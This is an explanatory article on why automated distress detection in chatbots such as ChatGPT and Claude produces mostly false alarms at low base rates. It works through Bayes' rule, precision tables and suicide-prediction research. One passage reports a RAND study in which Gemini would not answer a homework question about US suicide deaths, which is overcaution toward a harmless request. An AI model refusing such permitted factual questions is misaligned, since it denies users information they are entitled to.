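# Base rates, false positives and alert fatigue in automated distress detection

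## What do chatbots do when they detect distress, and how rare is it?

Automated distress detection is the use of software to find signs in people's writing that they may be suicidal, self-harming, psychotic or in some other acute crisis. Companies that run large chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), apply it to ordinary conversations as they happen. The software misses some people in danger and flags others who are fine. Very few people show such signs in any given week, and when the signs are rare enough, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the software is good. People who have to answer a stream of mostly false alarms tend to become less attentive to them, which is called alert fatigue.

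Nobody markets or regulates these general-purpose chatbots as health care, but people use them that way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. The article is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how bad things were, but she had been telling ChatGPT for months, in exchanges that run to nearly 1,800 pages. In a case like hers, the chat may be the only place to detect a warning.

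### One message, step by step

A user might tell a chatbot that she is a burden to everyone and would rather not be here next week. A distress detector processes that message, often along with some of the conversation before it. The detector can be a classifier, which is a small model that only sorts text into categories. It can also be a larger language model with written instructions on what to look for, or the chatbot itself, if it has been trained to recognise distress while composing an answer. Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, and also runs automated monitoring that can send a conversation to human reviewers.

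A classifier typically produces a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that 83 in 100 people whose messages get that score are in danger only if someone has checked the scores against real cases and adjusted them to fit. The company also chooses a threshold, and the detector flags anything that scores above it. A message with this score would be flagged at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.90. The flag may apply to the single message, the whole conversation or the user's account. When the chatbot is its own detector, there may be no separate score to inspect, and the only visible sign of a flag is a change in the reply.

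What happens after the flag depends on the response level, which is how far the action intrudes on the user's life.

### Response levels, from a banner to an emergency call

The mildest response is for the chatbot to suggest contacting a helpline, a doctor or a friend in its reply. Claude's banner goes slightly further, because it appears outside the conversation and does not depend on the model's wording. When the classifier flags a conversation, the banner lets the user chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their own country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic has set the classifier to flag both potential suicidal thinking and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist can get the banner too. The user decides what to do next and can ignore the banner.

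ChatGPT can also switch to a different model during a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company had begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a "safety router" that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models. At this level, nobody outside the conversation is told anything.

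The next step up is to alert other people. OpenAI began notifying parents in September 2025, and its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the process. A parent and a teenager first agree to link their accounts. If automated systems detect potential self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parents get an email, a text message and a push alert, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepted in advance that some alerts would be false, since it considered silence worse. A July 2026 note on the announcement's Finnish edition, *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), announced further alerts for teenagers whose accounts OpenAI bans for violent activity, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added alerts for eating disorders that August.

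OpenAI and outside testers disagree about whether the alerts arrive. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers at the institute (part of the non-profit Common Sense Media) set up more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but received no alerts. Over several weeks of wider testing the institute received four, some of them hours or days after the first crisis-level disclosure, according to Raj's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. OpenAI answered that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and a spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* suggested that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied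 that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert. It is hard to tell from the outside what went wrong, because a high threshold, a detector that waits for a pattern to build up, slow human review and a failure to detect distress would all look much the same to a parent who receives no alert.

Trusted Contact is the version for adults. OpenAI launched it in May 2026, and it works only for users who set it up beforehand:

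1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring finds talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly.
3. Trained reviewers look at the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), they do so before every notification and aim to finish in under an hour.
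4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app.

The message to the trusted contact gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and includes no transcript. The sample wording in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. According to the help page, a conversation goes to human review for this purpose only after ChatGPT has warned the user, so the user learns about the flag even if reviewers later dismiss it.

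The number of people with this protection is unknown. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number. When an NPR producer opened a new account in September 2026, the app never mentioned the feature. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it at first suggested she might be thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

Contact with emergency services is the most intrusive level, and for self-harm it is also the one with the least public information. In *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, but that it might refer imminent threats to other people after human review. A month later, in the parental controls announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was working out when to contact police or other emergency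 services, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent, although The Decoder reported that the system already did this. The deployed example therefore concerns danger to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* provides for referral to law enforcement "when appropriate" in a passage on violence.

Showing a helpline banner a million times a week costs a company almost nothing, but the company cannot have trained staff read a million conversations within the hour. So the higher the response level, the more it matters what share of the flags are correct. Describing that share requires a few terms from medical testing.

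### The four outcomes of a test

A detector either flags a person or does not, and the person either is in acute distress or is not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows these outcomes for a hypothetical detector used on 1,000 hypothetical people, 100 of whom are in acute distress.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In acute distress | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
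| Not in acute distress | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of people who are actually in distress. It describes the population and doesn't depend on the detector. If 100 of 1,000 people are in distress, prevalence is 10%.

Sensitivity, called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

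Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. The detector raised 125 flags and 80 were right, so its precision is 64%. People often confuse precision with sensitivity because both fractions have the same numerator, the 80 people correctly flagged. Precision divides that number by everyone flagged. Sensitivity divides it by everyone in distress, which gives a person in crisis's chance of being noticed. A reviewer looking at a flagged conversation needs the precision, because it is the chance that the flag is correct.

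The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80% divided by 5%, or 16. A flag multiplies the odds that the person is a true case by this ratio. In the table, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, before any flag. Among flagged people they are 80 to 45, or 16 to 9.

The detector's accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all 1,000 people it classed correctly, is 93.5% here. That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a detector would score if it never flagged anybody.

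Two more terms describe what happens to people rather than what the detector does. A missed crisis is a true case that gets no flag or no response. Missed crises include all 20 false negatives and any of the 80 correctly flagged cases that got no response, perhaps because a reviewer dismissed the flag. An unwarranted referral is a helpline prompt, notification or emergency call made for someone who did not need it.

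### How rare the signs are

The 10% in the table is far too high for a general chatbot. The best public figures come from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated how often three kinds of sign appeared in ChatGPT traffic. The last column below converts the user rates into numbers of people, using the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
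|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (users: explicit signs only; messages: also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Among 1,000 weekly users, one or two show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the invented table had 100 people in distress. At rates this low, most of even a good detector's flags can be false. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

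The counts of people are rough because the rates and the user total are almost a year apart. Multiplying them assumes that the rates held steady while the audience grew by about half, but new users may differ from earlier ones, and the models have changed. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million in the month of the estimates, which gives 1.2 million people with explicit suicidal signs. NPR used 900 million and got 1.35 million. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new user total in February but no new prevalence figures, and NPR was still using the 2025 data in September 2026.

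The rates also deserve some caution. OpenAI called them an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method can change them a lot. They count signs in text, not diagnoses, and the company did not give the error rate of the system that detects those signs. If that system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors alone would come to 0.1% of users, two thirds of the published suicide figure of 0.15%. That figure could also be too low, since it leaves out people who only hint.

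### Messages, conversations and users

The rate of distress in the same data depends on whether one counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each send 40 messages a week, in eight conversations of five messages. Two of them write about suicide, each in ten messages spread over four conversations. The prevalence is then 2 in 1,000 users (0.2%), 8 in 8,000 conversations (0.1%) or 20 in 40,000 messages (0.05%). The rate by user is highest because a single worrying message is enough to count a user, while that person's messages on other subjects lower the rate by message.

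OpenAI's figures show the same gap. For psychosis and mania, the message rate is about a seventh of the user rate, so an affected user sends, on average, about a seventh as many worrying messages as a typical user sends in total. If the typical user sends 40 messages a week, that is roughly six. The same calculation does not work for the suicide figures, because OpenAI used a wider definition for messages than for users.

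The share of users with at least one sign also grows as the window gets longer, while the share of messages need not. Someone who has one bad week in March is counted in that week and in the year, but not in the other 51 weeks. Multiplying the weekly 1.8 million by 52 could overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people may appear in more than one week.

Error rates can be measured per message or per person, and the two are easy to confuse. A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. But if the errors are independent, close to 4% of people who send 40 harmless messages a week will get at least one false flag in any given week.

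## Why are most alarms false even when the detector is accurate?

Suppose a detector checks a week of each ChatGPT user's conversations and either flags the user or doesn't. As before, assume there are 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1.8 million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Assume also that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. This specificity is somewhat generous, since the crisis filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) had 97.8% specificity for suicide.

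The detector flags 90% of the 1.8 million, or 1.62 million people. The other 1,198.2 million users show no such signs, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or just under 12 million people. Only about 12% of the 13.6 million flags are therefore correct.

The detector is working exactly as specified. It handles 99 out of every 100 unaffected users correctly, but there are 666 unaffected users for each one who shows signs of suicidal intent, and 1% of 666 is more than six people. Better specificity helps a great deal:

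| Specificity | True flags per week | False flags per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.62 million | 12 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.62 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1.62 million | 120,000 | 93% |

If the detector and the rate of distress stay the same, adding users increases the number of false flags but doesn't change precision. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and reached 1 billion in the summer, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At 99% specificity, growth from 900 million to 1.2 billion users adds 3 million false flags a week.

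### From counts to Bayes' rule

If we divide every count in the example by 1.2 billion, the counts become probabilities and the size of the audience drops out:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers filled in, that is 0.00135 ÷ (0.00135 + 0.009985), or 12% again.

This is a case of Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability. Write D for "this user is a true case" and F for "the detector flags this user". P(F | D) means the probability of a flag given that the user is a true case, which is the sensitivity. P(D | F) is the probability that the user is a true case given a flag, which is the precision. There are two ways to calculate the probability that both things hold for the same user. One can start with the true cases and ask how many get a flag, which gives P(D) × P(F | D), or start with the flags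 and ask how many are true cases, which gives P(F) × P(D | F). The two products must be equal, so dividing by P(F) gives the rule:

P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) ÷ P(F)

P(F) covers every flag, true or false, and writing it out as the sum of the two kinds produces the longer formula above.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Write it once for true cases and once for non-cases, then divide one by the other. P(F) cancels, which leaves

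odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds before a flag are 1 to 666. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds after a flag are therefore 90 to 666, or about 1 to 7.4, which is a probability of 12%.

The odds form makes it easy to calculate how a detector's precision changes from one population to another. The hypothetical detector in the earlier table of four outcomes had a likelihood ratio of 16, and 64% of its flags were correct because 10% of the people it screened were in distress. Among ChatGPT's users, where the rate is 0.15%, its precision would be 2.3%. The better detector, with a ratio of 90, would reach 91% precision in a group where 10% of people are true cases and 48% where 1% are. If it looked for psychosis or mania with the same ratio, about 6% of its flags would be correct, since OpenAI put the rate at 0.07% of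 weekly users. A developer who measures precision on a test set full of crisis messages will therefore get a much higher figure than the detector can achieve on live traffic.

### Why better sensitivity barely helps

If engineers improved the 99% specificity detector until it caught every true case, its precision would rise only from 12% to 13%. The detector would correctly flag 180,000 people it used to miss, which matters a lot to them, but there would still be 12 million false flags.

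Sensitivity can't go above 100%, so a detector that starts at 90% can increase its true flags by at most a ninth. The false positive rate has much more room to improve, since engineers might cut it to a tenth or a hundredth of its current value. A detector with only 50% sensitivity but 99.9% specificity would have a precision of 43%, more than three times that of the original. It would also miss 900,000 people a week, so precision alone is not a sound basis for choosing a detector.

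As a rule of thumb, if the false positive rate is higher than the prevalence, most flags will be false whatever the sensitivity. (Strictly, the comparison is with the odds, but for rare conditions the two are nearly the same.) For example, at a prevalence of 0.15%, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of unaffected people, most of its flags will be false even if it catches every affected person.

To find the specificity that a given precision requires, rearrange the odds formula:

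highest allowable false positive rate = sensitivity × odds before the flag × (1 − target precision) ÷ target precision

Specificity is one minus that rate. With sensitivity still at 90%, the requirements are:

| Target precision | Highest false positive rate | Required specificity | False flags per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 14.6 million |
| 25% | 0.41% | 99.59% | 4.9 million |
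| 50% | 0.135% | 99.865% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.015% | 99.985% | 180,000 |
| 99% | 0.0014% | 99.9986% | 16,000 |

Specificities this high are hard even to verify. If a detector raises no false flags on a sample of unaffected people, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show that a detector meets the 90% target, a company would need to run it on about 20,000 unaffected users without a single false flag. A test set of a few hundred conversations is too small to distinguish 99.9% specificity from 99.99%, although the lower figure would mean more than a million additional people falsely flagged each week.

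Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argued that this problem is limited to predictors that rely on a single sign. Their example is a logical rule that combines three variables. At a base rate of 100 in 100,000, it identifies 70% of true cases and wrongly flags nobody.

Combining signs can greatly improve precision. Suppose there are three mediocre signs, each present in 90% of true cases and 10% of non-cases. One sign alone would give a precision of 1.3% among ChatGPT's users. If the detector flags only people who show all three, and the signs are independent within each group, sensitivity falls to 73%, but the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and precision rises to 52%. However, signs in real conversations are seldom independent. For example, someone who writes bleak song lyrics may show all three without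 being in distress.

The example is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because any predictor with perfect specificity has perfect precision at any base rate. But it is hard to know that specificity is perfect. Finding no false positives among 1,000 non-cases would still be compatible with a false positive rate of 0.3%, which would reduce precision to 19% at the example's base rate.

### Where the argument comes from

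Rosen (1954) applied this reasoning to suicide in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* to show why infrequent events are hard to predict. He pointed out that the same limits apply to any other rare behaviour.

A year later he and the psychologist Paul Meehl generalised the point to psychological testing. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

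A rule that flags nobody would be wrong about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week, while the detector with 99% specificity is wrong about 12.2 million. A detector makes fewer mistakes than that rule only when its true flags outnumber its false ones, which means a precision above 50%. But counting mistakes this way treats an unneeded flag and a missed suicidal user as equally bad. That may be a reasonable starting point for sorting patients into diagnoses, but it makes little sense when the flag only brings up a helpline banner.

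*Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric wards of a Veterans Administration hospital. Staff rated them on many measures, including most of those that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and suicide attempts, but every effort to identify which patients would die by suicide or attempt it failed. There were too many false positives, partly because suicide was so rare. Of the patients classed as high-risk, 3.7% died by suicide in the next five years, compared with 0.9% of the others.

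By 1999, the same argument had appeared in computer security. Intrusion detection systems search a network's activity logs for signs of an attack, and attacks make up a tiny share of those logs. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. So 2 records in 100,000 would belong to an attack. If a detector caught every attack and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at that false positive rate, 58% would be. But with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which might seem low, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack.

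When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, a few systems came close to meeting it, but several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. His base rate was an educated guess, since hardly any data on real attacks existed. He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events expected, rather than with the number of harmless events, and this advice holds for other base rates too. The detector in the ChatGPT example has a false positive rate of only 1%, but it produces more than seven false flags for every true one.

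In October 2025 OpenAI made the same comparison with medicine in a footnote to its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," the company wrote, adding that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Axelsson had used the same prevalence in a teaching example, with a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The test would have to be right 99.99% of the time to produce as many true positives as false ones.

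OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the error rates of its detection system, outsiders can't work out how many false positives the company has decided to tolerate.

### How errors build up over many messages

So far the detector has made one decision per user per week. Many detectors make one per message, which gives them far more chances to be wrong about the same person.

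At the same false positive rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 95.1% chance (0.999^50) of getting no flags, if the errors are independent. That leaves about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. If every unaffected ChatGPT user sent 50 messages, 58 million of them would get at least one false flag. Even if the detector still caught 90% of the true cases, only 2.7% of the users it flagged would be true cases.

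A specificity of 99.9% per message therefore amounts to only about 95% per user. To reach 99.9% per user, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000 harmless messages.

Heavy users are the most likely to be falsely flagged. At the same error rate, someone who sends ten messages a week has a 1% chance of a false flag each week, and someone who sends 500 has a 39% chance. The chance of having been falsely flagged also grows over time. A person who sends 50 messages every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false flag, again if the errors are independent.

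Screening every message also gives the detector more chances to notice people who really are in danger. If someone sends ten messages about suicide in a week, a detector that catches only 20% of such messages has an 89% chance of catching at least one, assuming its misses are independent. So a company that screens every message can accept a low sensitivity per message in exchange for a very low false positive rate.

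But errors are rarely independent, because one person's messages resemble each other. A novelist writing about a suicidal character may set off the detector in every chapter, while someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may never set it off at all. This doesn't change the total number of wrongly flagged messages. At 0.1% of 50 messages, that is still an average of 0.05 per user, or 60 million across all the unaffected users. It does change how many people those messages belong to:

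share of users with a false flag = average false flags per user ÷ average false flags per wrongly flagged user

If wrongly flagged users average five false flags each, the share of users who get a false flag is 0.05 ÷ 5, or 1%. That is 12 million people, so precision by user returns to the 12% in the original example. In the extreme case, where the detector flags all 50 of a person's messages or none of them, only 0.1% of users get a false flag, and precision rises to 57%.

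When errors are correlated, the detector therefore falsely flags fewer people, but it is likely to flag the same people again in later weeks. Correlated errors also remove much of the benefit of having repeated chances to catch a true case. If the detector misses a message because the writer hints at suicide without naming it, it will probably miss that person's other nine messages too. The chance of catching that person could be much closer to 20% than to 89%.

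Errors can also be correlated between users. If a gloomy song becomes popular, the detector could falsely flag thousands of people in one day for quoting its lyrics. The long-run average might hardly change, but human reviewers would have far more alerts than usual to check that day.

To know how serious the problem is, a company has to measure errors for the unit it acts on. Axelsson treated each block of ten log records as one event because a typical intrusion affected about ten records. He thought a more careful study would use different units for different kinds of attack. In a chatbot, a banner might depend on a single message, while a notice to a parent might depend on a week of conversations. If each user sends 50 messages, multiplying the per-message error rate by 50 gives only an upper limit on the share of users wrongly flagged. The real share depends on how the errors cluster among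 users, so the company has to count the wrongly flagged users to find it.

### A flag that is usually wrong can still be informative

In the original example, 88% of flags are false, but a flag still multiplies the odds that a user is a true case by 90. The chance is 1 in 667 for a randomly chosen ChatGPT user, about 1 in 8 for a flagged user, and about 1 in 6,600 for an unflagged user. The detector narrows the search from 1.2 billion people to 13.6 million, and that smaller group includes nine tenths of the true cases.

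A ninetyfold increase is large by clinical standards. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculated that a tool would need a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a patient's risk from 1% to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25% and 99 to raise it to 50%. They doubted that tools for predicting suicide could achieve ratios of that size. One review they cite suggested, with some uncertainty, that the best machine-learning methods might achieve an odds ratio of 12.

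Those tools have a harder task than a distress detector, because they try to predict whether someone will die by suicide, while a distress detector only has to recognise what someone has already written. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it, so a flag that raises the odds of a suicidal statement ninetyfold is much weaker evidence that the writer will die by suicide.

Fanshawe and Fazel still thought that a modest increase in estimated risk could be useful. If a tool raises a patient's estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10%, the patient will most likely not die by suicide. But the factors behind the score may include something a clinician can treat, such as a recent failure to take medication. The clinician can also respond to the score by drawing up a safety plan with the patient, which costs relatively little and has shown promise in reducing suicidal behaviour. Fanshawe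 and Fazel wanted clinicians to use such tools alongside their own assessment, and warned against using the score alone to decide who gets help.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes intermediate policies that use waiting times to decide how to respond.

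Whether a company should act on a flag that has a 12% chance of being correct depends on the action. If it shows a helpline banner to all 13.6 million flagged users, 12 million of them see something they didn't need and can close it. If it sends every flagged conversation to a human reviewer, and each review takes five minutes, it needs about 28,000 people working full time. If it sends the police, officers turn up at the homes of 12 million people who showed no sign of suicidal intent. The detector's precision is the same in all three cases, so the company has to decide how much precision each response requires by weighing the harm of an unneeded response against the harm of a missed crisis.

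## What counts as a false alarm?

The 12% precision in the ChatGPT example applies to one target: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in what a user writes. With a different target, the same 13.6 million flags would have a different precision. A detector could be looking for any of four things:

- text that mentions suicide
- a person who is having suicidal thoughts
- a person who will attempt suicide
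- a person who will die by suicide

Each outcome is rarer than the one before it. The table below uses US estimates for 2024 from the CDC's *About Suicide Prevention* page. The last column shows how often a detector's flags would be right about each outcome if it detected serious suicidal thoughts perfectly, flagging exactly the 14.3 million adults who had them.

| Outcome in 2024 | People | Share of flags that would be right |
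|---|---|---|
| Seriously thought about suicide (adults) | 14.3 million | 100% |
| Planned an attempt (adults) | 4.6 million | 32% |
| Attempted suicide (adults) | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Died by suicide (all ages) | 48,824 | 0.3% |

The lower three percentages are upper limits, because they assume that everyone who planned, attempted or died was among the 14.3 million. So even a detector that identified suicidal thoughts perfectly would be wrong more than 99% of the time if its flags were treated as predictions of death. The newest figures are similar. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the national survey on mental health, reported that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 and 0.9% made an attempt.

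Real tools show the same gap. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon and colleagues (2018) calculated risk scores from health records. In the 90 days after a visit, 5.4% of the patients with the highest 5% of scores made a suicide attempt, while 0.26% died by suicide. Precision is about 20 times higher for attempts than for deaths, even though the flagged patients are the same.

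The four targets also overlap only partly. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when assessed earlier. Among people who had expressed them, 3.9% of psychiatric patients and 0.3% of people in other groups later died by suicide. The results varied a lot between studies. The link with later death was stronger in the four studies that recorded suicide plans, so the signs of planning or intent that OpenAI counts may be a stronger warning of later suicide than suicidal thoughts alone.

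### Text about suicide from people who may be fine

Chatbot users mention suicide for many reasons, and the words alone often don't show whether the writer is in danger.

| What the user writes | Is the user having suicidal thoughts? |
|---|---|
| A chapter in which a character plans suicide | Probably not, but some people write about themselves as fiction |
| The lyrics of a bleak song | Unclear: the user may just like the song |
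| A homework question about suicide rates | Probably not |
| "My friend says she wants to die" | Probably not, but the friend may be |
| A joke about dying before an exam | Hard to tell |
| An account of a suicide attempt ten years ago | Perhaps not now |
| "I've thought about it for years but I'd never do it" | Yes, but with no stated intention to act |

Every row could be a correct flag for a detector that looks for text about suicide. Only the last row is clearly correct for a detector that looks for suicidal thoughts, and even that flag would probably be wrong as a prediction of an attempt. A detector could correctly flag the thoughts of someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts and no intent every week for years, without an attempt ever following.

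Claude's classifier flags fiction as well as suicidal thinking, and Anthropic describes its purpose broadly, as finding moments when further resources could help. By that definition, a novelist who gets the helpline banner is not a false positive. She would be one if the target were people with suicidal thoughts, so an outside researcher using that target would calculate a lower precision from the same flags. The broad definition makes sense for a banner, since the classifier doesn't have to work out whether a story is really about its author, but it would be a poor reason to contact the novelist's family.

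Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous. When it tested Claude's replies to single messages, it put fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress in a separate ambiguous group. Its late-2025 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of the clearly risky messages and refused fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. The announcement gives no score for the ambiguous messages, where people would disagree about what counts as an error.

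The homework case has happened in testing. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which Google's Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Newer models may do better, but the example shows that a chatbot can react to a topic even when the user shows no sign of distress.

A public post about suicide may not show that its writer is at risk. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which tests a suicide-risk classifier on Reddit posts, notes that the posts may contain quotation, sarcasm, fiction or discussion of another person. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) uses separate categories for news reports, calls for action, stories of saved lives and personal accounts of coping. When a user writes about a friend, a flag can be wrong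 about the user and still be useful, because the user may pass the helpline number on.

Dark humour is difficult for people as well as software. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) collected 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for suicide memes and rated the severity of the suicidal content in each, using categories based on a clinical scale. Three content moderation tools, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, flagged 14% to 30% of the memes rated as showing no suicidality, but only 39% to 62% of those rated as showing suicidal thoughts. The ratings describe the memes, and nobody knew the posters' states of mind, so these percentages aren't error rates for detecting distress. The tools are also meant to find harmful content, which is different from both suicidal content and distress.

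Whether a mention of a past crisis counts as a false alarm can depend on a line in the prompt. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) instructed one of its language models to treat past suicide attempts as a sign of suicide risk "even if mentioned casually", and to classify anything ambiguous as suicidal. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of conversations with a therapy chatbot called Ash, instructed its model to separate suicidal thoughts and self-harm risk from general distress, and warned it that false positives do serious harm. A user who mentions an old attempt while talking about a bad week at work could be a true positive under the first prompt and a false positive under the second.

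Human labels don't fully settle such cases. The clinicians who helped build *DistressBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' crisis support, agreed less on identifying a crisis than on anything else they rated.

### When reviewers reread the errors

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a detector's measured precision can depend on the labels. The study used 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis counselling app in the western United States. Counsellors had labelled 14.7% of them as higher risk. The researchers trained a language model on most of the data and tested it on conversations it had not seen.

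In the test, the model flagged 33 conversations that counsellors had labelled lower risk. Four reviewers reread these false positives and found signs of suicidality in 20 of them (60.6%). Twelve involved emergency services or crisis teams, and 11 involved abuse. On a crisis line, though, many low-risk conversations probably mention suicidal thoughts, and the study doesn't report how many of the unflagged ones did. A counsellor can reasonably decide that someone has suicidal thoughts but is at low risk, and flagging that conversation would still be a false alarm about risk even though the thoughts were real.

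The reviewers also gave each conversation a new risk label. The paper's table shows that they judged 13 of the 33 to be higher risk, but its text implies that it was about 20. The published figures imply that the model raised about 89 flags in the test, about 56 of which matched the counsellors' labels, a precision of 63%. With the reviewers' labels, precision would rise to about 78% if 13 of the false positives were higher risk, or 85% if 20 were.

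Both figures probably make the model look better than it is. The reviewers reread only the conversations where the model and the counsellor disagreed, so they could relabel false positives as true positives but not the reverse. Had they also reread the 56 apparent true positives, they might have moved some to lower risk. They did find that the counsellor's label was sometimes too high, because they agreed with the model on 15 of the 32 lower-risk ratings that had been counted as misses.

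### How well can software predict suicide?

Borderline labels are much less of a problem when the target is death, which researchers can check against official records. But death is so rare that precision is very low.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had good overall accuracy (0.80 or higher), but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide. The review concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical use.

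Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reached a similar conclusion from 53 newer studies, which covered 35 million records. The outcomes were suicide and self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, close to the ratio of 11 that Fanshawe and Fazel calculated a tool would need to raise a patient's risk from 1% to 10%. Spittal and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to calculate the precision of such tools in different populations:

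| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | Precision at a ratio of 6 | Precision at a ratio of 10 | Precision at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
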